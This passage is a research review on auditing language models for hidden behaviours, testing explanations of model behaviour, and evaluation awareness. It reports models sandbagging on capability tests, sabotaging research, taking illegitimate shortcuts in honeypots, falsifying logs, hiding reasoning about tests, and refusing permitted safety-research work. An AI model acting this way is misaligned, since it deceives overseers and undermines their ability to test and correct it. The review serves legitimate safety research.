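Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, found that introspection adapters missed some planted behaviours and consistently reported others that weren't there. Their own adapter detected all seven planted behaviours and made about half as many false reports. They train it separately for each model using that model's training data, so it requires outside-the-box access as well as the weights.

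In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) train a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour but allow only a small share of its parameters to change. A model that already has the behaviour in some unknown situation should pick it up more easily than one that doesn't. They divide the score after this limited training by the score after unrestricted training. With 5% of parameters free to change, this ratio was 0.64 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on claiming to have run code that it hadn't run, a habit that nobody had planted. The ratio was 0.00 for both angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that an extensive search of prompts had never produced.

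The method also separated seven AuditBench models from an unaltered one, even though the training examples were only loosely related to the planted behaviours. The researchers had picked these seven because their behaviours were already fairly clear. An auditor must suspect the behaviour and have another model or behaviour for comparison, but doesn't need to know what triggers it. Kane and colleagues have not yet compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

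Auditors can fail even with such tools. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest run by the UK AI Security Institute with five models, some of which deliberately underperformed on tests of their abilities. The auditors classified one model correctly using prompts, transcripts and activation probes, and two when they could also train the models. Training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of every underperforming model, which would be useful to a developer who wants to know what a model can do. But it sometimes improved the other models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been holding back.

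### What the success rates depend on

AuditBench counts a run as successful if any of ten guesses is right. Someone with the list of 14 behaviours could name ten of them and succeed 71% of the time without asking the model a question. The investigator had no such list, but could add a general guess such as "it flatters the user" without penalty. In practice, somebody has to check each of the ten guesses, and many can be false alarms, as in the stroke audit.

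All 56 models have a planted behaviour, so the benchmark can't show how often an investigator would wrongly flag a model without one. Other contests included harmless models, and their results differed widely. In the UK contest, the auditors at first flagged all three harmless models, which had distracting but innocent habits. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a person working with an auditing agent caught all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two harmless ones. Those saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did.

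An auditor's prior knowledge can matter more than the choice of tool. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), a set of black-box methods did not detect a planted loyalty until the auditor learned whom the model served. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports that the behaviour an automated auditor draws out of a coding agent can depend on the resources the auditor receives, such as the code the agent works on.

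The ranking of tools may also change with a better investigator. The investigator tested, Claude Haiku 4.5, did much better with a program that wrote varied prompts for it. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that stronger investigators may need less help of this kind. If so, the lead of the winning black-box tools would shrink. A stronger investigator might also make better use of a long, noisy list of features. Because the researchers tested only one investigator, the size of either effect is unknown.

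### How much of the 2024 argument survives

An auditor with white-box access can also use every black-box tool. AuditBench therefore shows only that certain black-box tools helped the investigators it tested more than certain white-box tools did, not that black-box access is better. Each investigator had at most one extra tool, so the experiment did not test how well an investigator would do with the best black-box and white-box tools together.

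More access can also harm an audit. The investigator's success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3% when it could steer the model towards honesty, though an ideal auditor could have ignored the unhelpful tool. An audit has limited time, and following misleading internal evidence leaves less of it for questioning the model. Casper and colleagues call deeper access necessary but not sufficient for rigour. These experiments strongly support the claim that it is not sufficient, but cast some doubt on whether it is necessary, at least for behaviours that a few dozen well-chosen prompts can bring out.

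The argument is stronger for access to training data and for permission to train the model. Searching the training data was key to the hidden-objective game, but AuditBench offered no comparable search, since the planted data would have revealed the answer. Auditors may not need a copy of the weights for some of this work. Some developers already let customers train a model through an online service, and Kane and colleagues suggest adapting such services for their method. Some "black-box" tools, such as having the model continue raw documents or write the user's messages, require no view of the activations but do require control over the text format, which a standard chat service may not allow.

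The value of deeper access also depends on what investigators are trying to establish. In AuditBench, they have to identify what a model does, and they can often do that by asking it good questions. In the hidden-objective game, they have to find out why the model behaves as it does. The evidence that deeper access helps is stronger there, although it comes from one model, four human teams and an agent that its developers tuned on the same game. To compare the kinds of access fairly, researchers would have to give capable investigators every black-box tool, give some of them the weights as well and others the training data, include models with no planted behaviour, and ask investigators to explain the cause of each behaviour as well as identify it.

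## Explaining unplanned behaviour by changing the input

When a model does something odd that nobody planted, researchers have no known cause to check an explanation against, and several explanations may sound equally plausible.

Counterfactual simulatability is one way to test explanations in this situation. By this standard, an explanation is good if it helps someone predict how the model will behave on edited inputs. Suppose a model diagnoses heart disease in a 60-year-old and explains that the patient's age was decisive. Anyone who believes this will expect a different diagnosis for a 40-year-old with the same symptoms. The tester can check that prediction by running the model on the edited description, without knowing the true cause beforehand.

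People can often guess the model's answer without any explanation, so *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) has a predictor answer twice, first without the explanation and then with it. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) runs the same two phases with both human users and language models as predictors. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turn the difference into a score:

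gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If explanations raise a predictor's accuracy from 70% to 79%, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30%. A negative gain means that the explanations mislead.

The score depends on choosing sensible edits. Mayne and colleagues cite a model's explanation that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the hummingbird weighs two grams and the pea only one. If the question is changed to whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, the predictor has to guess what weight the model would give for a dollar bill, which has little to do with the explanation.

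### An automated search for causes

Most earlier tests of this kind supplied the cause themselves, for instance by adding "a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B" to a question. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, describe a program called CHIVE that looks for odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and then searches for its cause:

1. Have the model under study answer a prompt 30 times. Most of the prompts come from WildChat.
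2. Have a second model, Claude Opus 4.6, read the answers and rate how unexpected they are. If they are odd enough, and the odd behaviour occurs in at least 30% of them, it writes a yes-or-no question that detects the behaviour in a single answer. This question stays the same for the rest of the investigation.
3. Have Opus run 5 to 15 experiments. Each one edits the prompt, collects 30 new answers and measures how often the behaviour now occurs.
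4. Have a judge score how well the experiments support the proposed explanation, and discard weakly supported ones.

The judge is also Opus 4.6, so it is independent only in that it did not run the experiments. Karvonen and colleagues therefore don't treat the explanations as true. In their later tests, they use only the measured effects of the edits as correct answers. A full investigation costs about two dollars.

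Steps 1 and 3 use 30 answers because single answers vary by chance, so one answer from before an edit and one from after may differ even if the edit has no effect. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) compares whole sets of answers for this reason. With 30 answers before the edit and 30 after, the standard error of the difference between the two rates is at most about 13 percentage points. In their tests, Karvonen and colleagues count an edit as effective if it moves the rate by at least 50 points and as ineffective if it moves it by at most 15, and they leave out edits in between.

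### A misread function

In one of CHIVE's investigations, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain an animation script. The script contained a function, randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by max, rounds down, and adds min. For randomNum(10, 2), the rounded product is a whole number from 0 to 9, so the result is between 2 and 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and it made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 answers. After the investigator renamed the parameters to a and b, it made the mistake in one of 30.

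Further edits narrowed down the cause:

| Edit to the prompt | Answers with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| None (max, min) | 87% |
| Names changed to a, b | 3% |
| Names changed to a, min | 17% |
| Names changed to max, offset | 7% |
| Names changed to upper, lower | 57% |
| Function shown without the rest of the script | 93% |
| Comment added to explain what each parameter does | 73% |
| Request to look for bugs | 43% |

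The names don't affect what the function computes, and the rest of the prompt stayed the same, so the renaming must have caused the improvement. Replacing either name removes most of the errors, while renaming the pair to "upper" and "lower", which also suggest the ends of a range, leaves more than half of them. This supports CHIVE's explanation that the pair of names misleads the model. The rest of the script can't be responsible, because the mistake was just as common without it.

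The investigator was too quick to dismiss another explanation, that Gemma avoids pointing out bugs in order to seem helpful. Its reason was that Gemma still made the mistake 43% of the time when asked to look for bugs, but that request halved the error rate. The request may only have made Gemma more careful, which would fit the explanation about names, but the experiment doesn't rule out the one about seeming helpful.

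None of this shows how the names mislead Gemma. The cause is unlikely to be an inability to do the sum, because Gemma's answers usually trace the arithmetic correctly before stating the wrong range. The model may be recalling a standard function that does return numbers between a minimum and a maximum, or it may work out the correct range and then replace it with the one the names suggest. Either process would produce roughly the results in the table, and Karvonen and colleagues therefore limit their explanations to claims about behaviour. That is enough for a programmer who wants to avoid the mistake, but a developer who wants to retrain the model might need to know which explanation is right.

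### Tools that read activations

Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether interpretability tools help predict the effects of edits. A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read a conversation and a claim, for example that renaming the two parameters would change how often the mistake occurs by at least 30 points. It estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some runs it could make up to five calls to an activation oracle, a natural-language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder.

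The table gives the results for 1,294 claims about Gemma. Each number is the probability that the predictor rated a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Information available | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
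| With sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

No tool helped any of the predictors, and two of the tools made Gemini's predictions much worse. The tools also did not help Opus with claims about a second model, Qwen3-8B. Allowing more calls made no difference, nor did having Claude Fable 5 spend a night improving the prompts and settings.

The predictors did make some use of the tools. In an August 2026 blog post about the work, Karvonen and colleagues report that one description of Gemma's activations read "likely generating a random integer between min and max", which helped the predictor see that the names were causing the behaviour. In another case, a user asked about streamers' goals on the video site Twitch without naming a channel, and Gemma filled in "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool in the prompt. But xqc is a famous streamer, and the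 descriptions were full of references to famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would have no effect.

Karvonen and colleagues found that the autoencoder's descriptions nearly always mentioned both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour, but stated that one caused the other for only three of 479 true claims. Vaguer clues were common but added almost nothing to what the predictor could already read in the conversation. The descriptions also made the predictor more likely to answer that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that changed the behaviour and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that didn't.

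The same kinds of tool have sometimes exposed planted behaviours, because an investigator could look for traces of the training that did not come from the text. In CHIVE's cases, the cause is usually visible in the prompt, but it is hard to tell which part matters.

Defenders of these tools often recommend using them to suggest hypotheses, which researchers can then check by other means. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had revealed the cause of a behaviour, including the rhyme that Claude had planned. Given only a description of each behaviour, two older Claude models included the published cause among their first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. If a language model can produce the right hypothesis this easily, investigators mostly need help choosing between hypotheses.

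The test allowed the tools only to read activations. Karvonen and colleagues excluded steering and activation patching because changing a model's internal values comes close to running the edit whose result the predictor was supposed to forecast. This makes the comparison fair but leaves out the interpretability methods best suited to questions about causes. The result is therefore strong evidence against inferring causes from activations alone, but it doesn't count against methods that intervene on them.

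Interpretability was also unnecessary in these cases, since anyone who can query the model can test an edited input. Developers use activation readers where no clean edit exists, for example to judge whether a model believed it was allowed to get around a restriction. Such a belief is reassuring only if the model would have respected the restriction without it, which is again a causal claim. Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating causal claims from these tools as suggestive evidence until the tools do better on cases researchers can check. More sophisticated behaviour might leave clearer traces in the activations than a coding mistake does, but nobody has shown this yet.

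### Models that predict their own responses

A tester can also ask the model itself whether an edit would change its answer. Karvonen and colleagues tried this with two kinds of hint, a user's opinion about a moral dispute and a suggested answer to a multiple-choice question. In half of the cases, removing the hint changed the model's usual answer. They then trained the models on about 40,000 yes-or-no questions from CHIVE investigations, none of which targeted hints. Their published error rates imply these accuracies:

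| Model | Hint | Before training | After training | Opus 4.8 as predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | User's opinion | 50% | 86.5% | 77.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | Suggested answer | 50% | 65% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | User's opinion | 50% | 55.5% | 64.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Suggested answer | 59% | 72% | 79.5% |

Before training, the small model nearly always answered that the hint had mattered, and the large one nearly always answered that it had not. Training improved both, but Opus, given the same conversation to read, still did better in three of the four rows. On new CHIVE cases, the trained models and Opus did about equally well.

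A model can succeed at this task without observing its own workings. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same data about Qwen, and then both on the same data about Llama. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model predicted it. Both had apparently learned how the target model tends to behave, as any outside observer might.

*Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that is harder to explain by changing the input. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to predict how its answer would change without a certain cue, using its behaviour before training as the answer key. A penalty discouraged changes in its ordinary behaviour, but some of its answers changed anyway. Where the old and new behaviour called for different predictions, the model's prediction matched the new behaviour 79% of the time for multiple-choice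 hints, 82% for moral judgements and 63% for refusals, even though the training labels described only the old behaviour.

Guo and colleagues then patched activations from one multiple-choice question into another. Patches that changed the model's answer usually changed its prediction in the same direction (a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 for a model trained without the penalty). This suggests that the answer and the prediction share part of their computation. Each of their tasks had one known cue, whereas CHIVE's cases have thousands of different causes. Karvonen and colleagues suspect, but are unsure, that a model facing such variety may need much more training before it shows any self-knowledge. Earlier experiments with hints also gave conflicting results.

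### Asking for reasons

A question such as "would your answer change without the hint?" names a possible cause, whereas "why did you answer that?" requires the model to find the cause itself. Karvonen and colleagues trained the same models to give full explanations, with much weaker results. The large model's accuracy at mentioning a hint only when it had mattered rose from 59% to 68%. The small model attributed its answers to the user's opinion in 84% of the cases where that opinion had mattered and 82% of those where it hadn't. On CHIVE cases, the trained models' explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations were confident, specific and often wrong.

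Mayne and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion. They had 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, make and explain 7,000 decisions, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will resign. The gain from the explanations ranged from 11% to 37%, depending on the model. A model's own explanations also helped 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer.

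The tasks probably account for much of the difference. Each decision in Mayne and colleagues' experiment depends on a short list of facts, so a brief explanation can cover the ones that matter, whereas CHIVE selects behaviour that is already surprising. Even in their experiment, the average gain was 43% for diabetes but only 6% for moral dilemmas, and between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car hit four men when it could have swerved into four women. It explained that it preferred not to intervene, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the men and women.

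An explanation can also become more convincing without becoming more accurate. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models had to edit an input to change their own decision. Larger models succeeded more often. Prompts that guided the models through a rationale made their edits smaller and closer to what people would choose, but less likely to change the decision.

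The reasoning that many models write before they answer has similar gaps. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that when a prompt included a suggested answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. The paper also cites a warning that such tests can overstate the problem. In another example, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by using a memorised shortcut for numbers of about that size, but when asked for its method, it described adding digit by digit and carrying the one. Researchers found the shortcut only by tracing the model's internal features.

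CHIVE finds such omissions without planting a hint. Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always picked *Phineas and Ferb*, and its reasoning mentioned that the show was a big hit. But *Phineas and Ferb* was first on the list, and when the investigator moved it to the end, the model picked it in only four of 30 answers. In another case, a user described Woodrow Wilson as "the world's first fascist dictator" in an alternate history. The model wrote about a peace-seeking Wilson in 29 of 30 answers, and in 27 of them its reasoning did not discuss how to portray him. When a fictional name replaced Wilson's, the model portrayed the character as peace-seeking in only three answers.

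The written reasoning is still worth reading. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that it tends to be accurate when the model needs it to solve the problem, though a model may continue to reason long after it has settled on an answer. Predictors in the CHIVE experiments scored 0.87 when they could read a model's reasoning and 0.81 when the model answered directly. The two scores come from different sets of claims, so the reasoning may not explain the whole difference.

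### The case for a behavioural science of AI

*AI Behavioral Science* (2026), which grew out of a 2025 workshop, proposes using the methods of psychology and economics to study AI systems in general, not just driving networks. AI systems' designs are often secret and too complex to use for predicting behaviour. Cherep and colleagues describe the work as observation, perturbation and interpretation. For example, researchers can record an agent's steps while it shops online, to see whether it compares all the products or stops at the first acceptable one. They can then alter prices and ratings on the web pages it visits. In such experiments, agents reacted far more strongly than people to every factor tested.

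The last step is to find a decision rule that fits the choices and predicts new ones. Suppose an agent divides money with a partner and acts as if it maximised

own payment + w × partner's payment.

The agent prefers 6 dollars each to 10 for itself and nothing for its partner, so 6 + 6w > 10 and w must be above 2/3. It also prefers 10 for itself and 4 for its partner to 7 each, so 10 + 4w > 7 + 7w and w must be below 1. The rule therefore predicts that it will prefer 5 dollars each to 8 for itself alone, since that requires only w > 0.6. The rule summarises the agent's choices, though the agent may never calculate anything like w. A wrong prediction would be evidence against the rule.

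CHIVE's better cases show that the approach can work. The explanation of the randomNum mistake predicts how other parameter names will affect the behaviour, although the investigator tested it on only one function. Such an explanation is useful even if nobody knows how the network implements the behaviour, provided that each edit changes only what the experimenter intends and that the behaviour doesn't depend on incidental details of wording.

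### Confounded edits and trivial rewording

Changing one detail in a prompt can also change what a model assumes about other details, even when the prompt has no visible mistake. *AI Behavioral Science* cites an experiment by Gui and Toubia in which a language model played a customer. When the prompt gave a high price for a product, the model also inferred that competing products were expensive. If it still bought the product, a researcher might wrongly conclude that price didn't affect its choice. The researcher can state the competitors' prices in the prompt or ask the model what it assumes about them.

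Karvonen and colleagues had a language model flag edits that changed more than one thing, and this removed about 10% of the remaining claims. The check compares the two texts, so it would probably miss an unstated inference like the one about competitors.

A bigger problem is that trivial rewording can also change the output. In some of CHIVE's cases, small changes to a prompt changed a story's heroine from Sarah to Anna. If an experimenter deletes a sentence and gets Anna, the effect is real, but many other small changes might have done the same, so the sentence explains very little. To detect this, the experimenter also needs to test edits that should make no difference. Rauba and colleagues replace each word of a prompt with words close in meaning and measure how far the answers shift beyond their normal variation. If a model's legal advice depends on the client's name, for example, that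 deserves investigation. *AI Behavioral Science* recommends reporting how much every behavioural finding changes across paraphrases and formats.

To deal with rewording, Karvonen and colleagues first removed claims whose proposed cause was too vague, which eliminated between a third and two thirds of them. They then described each remaining edit by its purpose, such as "change the athlete to a musician", and had an agent carry it out again in new words. About 90% of the remaining claims survived this test. The activation readers were no more useful on the full set of claims, so the filters did not produce that result. But the filters show that even an investigator free to edit the prompt often fails to find a clear cause. More capable models also yielded fewer clear causes, so the method may become less productive as models improve.

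A decision rule can also fail because the model has more than one way of behaving. *AI Behavioral Science* cites an experiment in which training a model on one narrow task made its answers to unrelated questions broadly harmful. Prompts can also give a model different personas with different preferences. The agent with w between 2/3 and 1 might share generously as an assistant but keep everything when told to act as a negotiator. Repeating the first experiment with any number of paraphrases would never reveal this, so the researcher also has to vary the role and find out which cues make the agent switch.

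## Systems that behave differently when tested

A test predicts behaviour in use only if the system doesn't respond to the test itself. In the lava simulation, an agent that relied on guardrails passed nearly every test but failed in almost half of its real episodes. In language models, researchers study this problem as evaluation awareness, which is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, or its tendency to assume that it is.

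"Evaluation awareness" can mean that a system is able to tell a test from real use, that it says when it is being tested, or that it behaves differently as a result. Only the different behaviour makes a test result misleading. However, many published figures measure how often a model remarks on being tested, because such remarks are the easiest to count.

How often a model mentions being tested can be a misleading measure of how well it recognises tests. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports on simulated research tasks that the UK AI Security Institute gave to several models. When it reasoned before answering, Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the possibility of a test in 36.3% of cases, and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%. But Opus 4.5 was slightly better than Sonnet 4.5 at telling tests from real work when the researchers asked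 it to. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but the institute couldn't read its reasoning.

The evidence on OpenAI's models conflicts in a similar way. According to Forkast, the safety lab Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned an alignment test in 16% of samples, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Yet SEIKOURI's *AI Safety Scores Measure the Exam, Not the Agent* reports that in December 2026 OpenAI observed more evaluation awareness in each new generation of its models.

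### Measures that barely agree

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar et al., June 2026) compared several measures of evaluation awareness on 37 open-weight models with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters. To measure how well models detect tests, the researchers used 500 conversations, some from tests and some from real use. A model's score was the probability that it rated a random test conversation as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. Of the 37 models, 24 did better than chance. The best, Qwen3-14B, scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in earlier research. Training a model to follow instructions raised its score by 0.05 to 0.17, while a tenfold increase in size added about 0.07.

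Much of this ability turned out to be sensitivity to format. Benchmarks often consist of multiple-choice questions or use stiff, impersonal wording. Nayan and colleagues therefore used a second collection, in which some test prompts were casual and some real requests looked like benchmark questions. The best score on this collection was 0.622. An instruction-trained version of Gemma 2 with nine billion parameters fell from 0.676 to 0.508, close to chance.

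To see whether the models acted on such cues, the researchers gave 35 of them 200 harmful requests, with and without an added remark about the situation:

| Added remark | Average share of requests the models complied with |
|---|---|
| None | 18.0% |
| This is a real situation | 12.2% |
| A grader will assess the response | 13.2% |

The "real" and "graded" remarks both made the models more careful on average, and their effects differed by only one percentage point. These averages offer little support for Nayan and colleagues' claim that safety scores are too optimistic because models adapt to tests. A simpler reading is that any remark suggesting that the answer matters makes the models refuse more often. Individual models could react much more strongly. In Qwen2-7B, a hypothetical framing raised compliance by 30 points.

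The researchers then scored each model on six measures of detection, internal signals and changes in behaviour, and correlated every pair of measures. Only one of the 15 correlations was statistically significant. How well a model detected tests in the 500 conversations was unrelated to how well it detected them when format was controlled (−0.18), and to how well a probe could distinguish tests from real use using the model's activations (−0.11).

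With about 35 models, a correlation has to reach roughly 0.34 in either direction to be significant, so the study could easily have missed moderate links. Many of the small models also scored close to chance on detection, and the differences between them are mostly noise, which weakens any correlation. The data do rule out using one score as a substitute for the other five.

The only clear link was that models better at spotting tests changed their behaviour less when a remark reframed a harmful request (a correlation of −0.79). This held after the researchers controlled for model size. In these models, then, being better at recognising tests did not go with being more sensitive to them.

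### Comparing test transcripts with real work

A tester who wants to remove the signs of a test first has to know where they come from. The UK AI Security Institute's method separates signs in the task from signs in the environment, meaning the simulated user, tools and files:

1. Collect records of real work. The institute used its own staff's sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.
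2. Have a language model summarise the task in each record, and run those same tasks in the test environment, where another model plays the user and produces the tools' responses.
3. Run the scenarios of interest in the same environment. Here, the model helped with safety research at an AI company and had opportunities to sabotage it.
4. Show the model under study two records and ask which is more likely to come from a test. Alternatively, load one record into its context and ask whether that was a test.

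The records from steps 1 and 2 contain the same kinds of task, so a model that can tell the two sets apart must be using the environment. If it can't, but still recognises the scenarios from step 3, it is recognising them from the task.

Souly and colleagues built their environment on Petri, the automated tester, which tended to invent suspiciously convenient tools, so they gave it the tools and instructions of a realistic coding agent. Sonnet 4.5 rated the improved version less test-like than the original in 74% of comparisons. On ordinary tasks, most models did worse than chance at telling the environment's records from those of real work, and the best, Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. All of them still rated the sabotage scenarios as more test-like than real work, often citing the high stakes.

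Using the model under study as the judge has an advantage over training a separate classifier, which might miss a cue that the model uses. But the model's judgements can also miss such cues, because a model can respond to a cue without being able to report it.

The count of spontaneous remarks also depends on how repeated attempts are counted. Petri can rewind a conversation and try again, for instance after the model voices suspicion. If a model calls the first attempt a test but not the second, its rate is 0% if only the last attempt counts, 100% if a remark in any attempt counts, and 50% if the attempts are averaged. Souly and colleagues report these measures separately.

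Signs of testing in the task itself are much harder to remove. An agent rarely gets a real chance to sabotage safety research, so the request itself looks unusual. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* likewise finds that evaluation awareness in open-weight models depends more on how plausible the task is than on how realistic the scenario looks. Souly and colleagues argue that such awareness need not invalidate a test, because the same task would raise the same suspicion in real use. This argument is good when the real tasks match the tested ones, but weaker for an agent that works in one place for weeks and could gather evidence that its actions have real effects.

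The institute found no confirmed sabotage, but Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research. One incident suggests that these refusals were not just a reaction to testing. When a researcher asked Sonnet 4.5 in an ordinary chat to format text describing the test scenarios, it declined because the task would assist research involving deception or the measurement of harmful capabilities.

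### Worse in evaluations than in production

An agent working on a long task may have to decide whether to continue after meeting a warning or restriction. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled these decisions in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in production (real use). For each model, they calculated the difference between its success rates in an evaluation and on real decisions that tested a comparable distinction.

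All six models did worse in the evaluations. The usual worry about evaluation awareness is the opposite, that a model will behave well during testing and badly afterwards.

Hsu and Arnesen then changed what the agents were told about the evaluation. Telling an agent only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was testing had a large effect. Being told the correct objective moved an agent's success rate in the opposite direction from being told an incorrect one. According to SEIKOURI, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded 92% of the time when told that the test checked whether it respected warnings, and 18% of the time when told that the same test checked its resistance to prompt injection.

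A prompt injection is text placed in a web page or file to give an agent new commands. An agent that expects one has a reason to distrust any unexpected instruction, including a genuine warning. This would explain how an agent could fail the test by trying to act safely.

The 92% is not a better estimate of real behaviour than the ordinary evaluation score, because telling an agent that a test checks respect for warnings more or less tells it to respect warnings. The experiment shows that a model's guess about the objective can change its score. It does not show that wrong guesses caused the gap between evaluation and production, for which the evidence is weaker. The gap was largest in the models that most often stated a wrong objective, but there were only six models, and they may differ in other ways.

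The evaluations may also have contained harder decisions than production, despite the attempt to match them. *A Framework for Eval Awareness* calls this evaluation-deployment mismatch and distinguishes it from awareness of being tested. Suppose a company tests a model by having it design a firm's security system, and the model treats the task as real. It may still act differently once deployed if its job involves people, tools or duties that the test left out, and making the test more convincing wouldn't prevent this.

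### One added line

Eight days after OpenAI's study appeared, an informal experiment found a very different effect from simply mentioning testing. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes runs in a honeypot, a task with a tempting but illegitimate shortcut. In one of the two conditions compared, the prompt began with "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour."

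| Model | Runs with a shortcut, without the line | With the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The line removed about four fifths of Fable 5.2's shortcuts and hardly affected its predecessor. peralice calls the work very tentative and later withdrew the post's original title, which had described the model as paranoid. The experiment used a single environment, and peralice chose this line because it had looked the most informative of the changes tried in an earlier experiment. The result is good evidence that one sentence can have a large effect on this model, but a poor estimate of the average effect of such sentences.

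Fable 5.2 took shortcuts in only about 10% of runs across a wider set of honeypots, compared with about 30% for the next-best model, Claude Opus 5.5. But it did exploit flaws in a coding task where nobody had planted them as bait. If that pattern holds on more tasks, the honeypots are making the model look more honest than it is, which is the opposite of the error OpenAI found.

### Why the findings differ

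The wording of the cue probably accounts for part of the disagreement. Hsu and Arnesen's agents were told only that they were in an evaluation, so they still had to guess its purpose. The honeypot included a line stating that the benchmark measured "agent behaviour", which comes close to naming the right objective. OpenAI's results suggest that such a hint should improve behaviour. But the wording can't be the whole explanation, because Fable 5.1 read the same line and its behaviour barely changed.

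If an agent already treats a scenario as a test, announcing the test adds no information, and the agent's behaviour may stay the same even though its assumption is affecting every decision. A null result from an added cue is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers know how often the agent treated scenarios as tests without the cue. In *WARP*, a study of six frontier models on four benchmarks for browser agents, the models classified more than half of the records on every benchmark as evaluations.

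On one of those benchmarks, DoomArena, which measures how often prompt injections succeed, an explicit evaluation cue lowered the attack success rate by 10.9 percentage points, but a neutral cue of the same length did not. This is an important control that peralice's two-way comparison lacked.

A model's guess about the purpose of a test seems to affect its behaviour even when nobody has told it the purpose. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* sorted Qwen3-32B's remarks about being tested into those that treated the prompt as a test of its ability to follow instructions and those that treated it as a test of its limits. Compliance was 24 to 46 points higher in the first group. *Models May Behave Worse When Eval Aware* argues that a model may notice that a setting is artificial and conclude that it should play along. Averaging both kinds of guess together as "evaluation awareness" could easily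 produce an effect near zero.

Some of the best causal evidence for the conventional worry comes from editing a model's written reasoning. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a 2025 talk from Apollo Research, reports that covert misbehaviour increased when researchers removed reasoning about being tested and decreased when they inserted such reasoning from another transcript. OpenAI's later comparison showed the opposite effect. Apollo's scenarios tested for scheming, where a model that suspects a test can fairly easily guess what the tester hopes to see. A warning in the middle of a long coding task is more ambiguous.

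A model's awareness of being tested can also depend on the scenario's incentives. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, examined part of the training of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. In alignment tests, the share of samples that mentioned alignment testing rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no such tests. In tests of ability, that share stayed at zero. In one scenario, the model was told that it was being evaluated and that a high score would block its release. Its reasoning about evaluation increased over training in that version, but not in the version where a low score would block release.

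Schoen and Nitishinskaya use "metagaming" for the broader habit of reasoning about scoring or oversight that isn't part of the scenario's story. This reasoning can be wrong. For example, a model can correctly identify an alignment test but wrongly conclude that the test rewards obedience. Metagaming therefore accompanied both good and bad behaviour, so researchers are unlikely to find one correction that applies to every test score.

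### Suppressing recognition from inside

A model's written reasoning only partly shows whether it is responding to being tested. After o3's alignment training, metagaming (reasoning about the test itself) in one scenario about falsifying logs fell from 54.9% of samples to 2.7%, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have learned to value good behaviour for its own sake, or it may have learned not to write down its thoughts about the test. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell which, because the transcripts look the same either way.

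A model's activations can contain information that its answers don't reveal. Nayan and colleagues asked models whether particular questions were part of their developers' oversight of them, then reworded the questions. The nine-billion-parameter Gemma's accuracy fell from 57.5% to 33.8%. But a probe trained on activations from the original wording still separated oversight questions from the others almost perfectly, scoring at least 0.98 on the rewritten prompts for every model.

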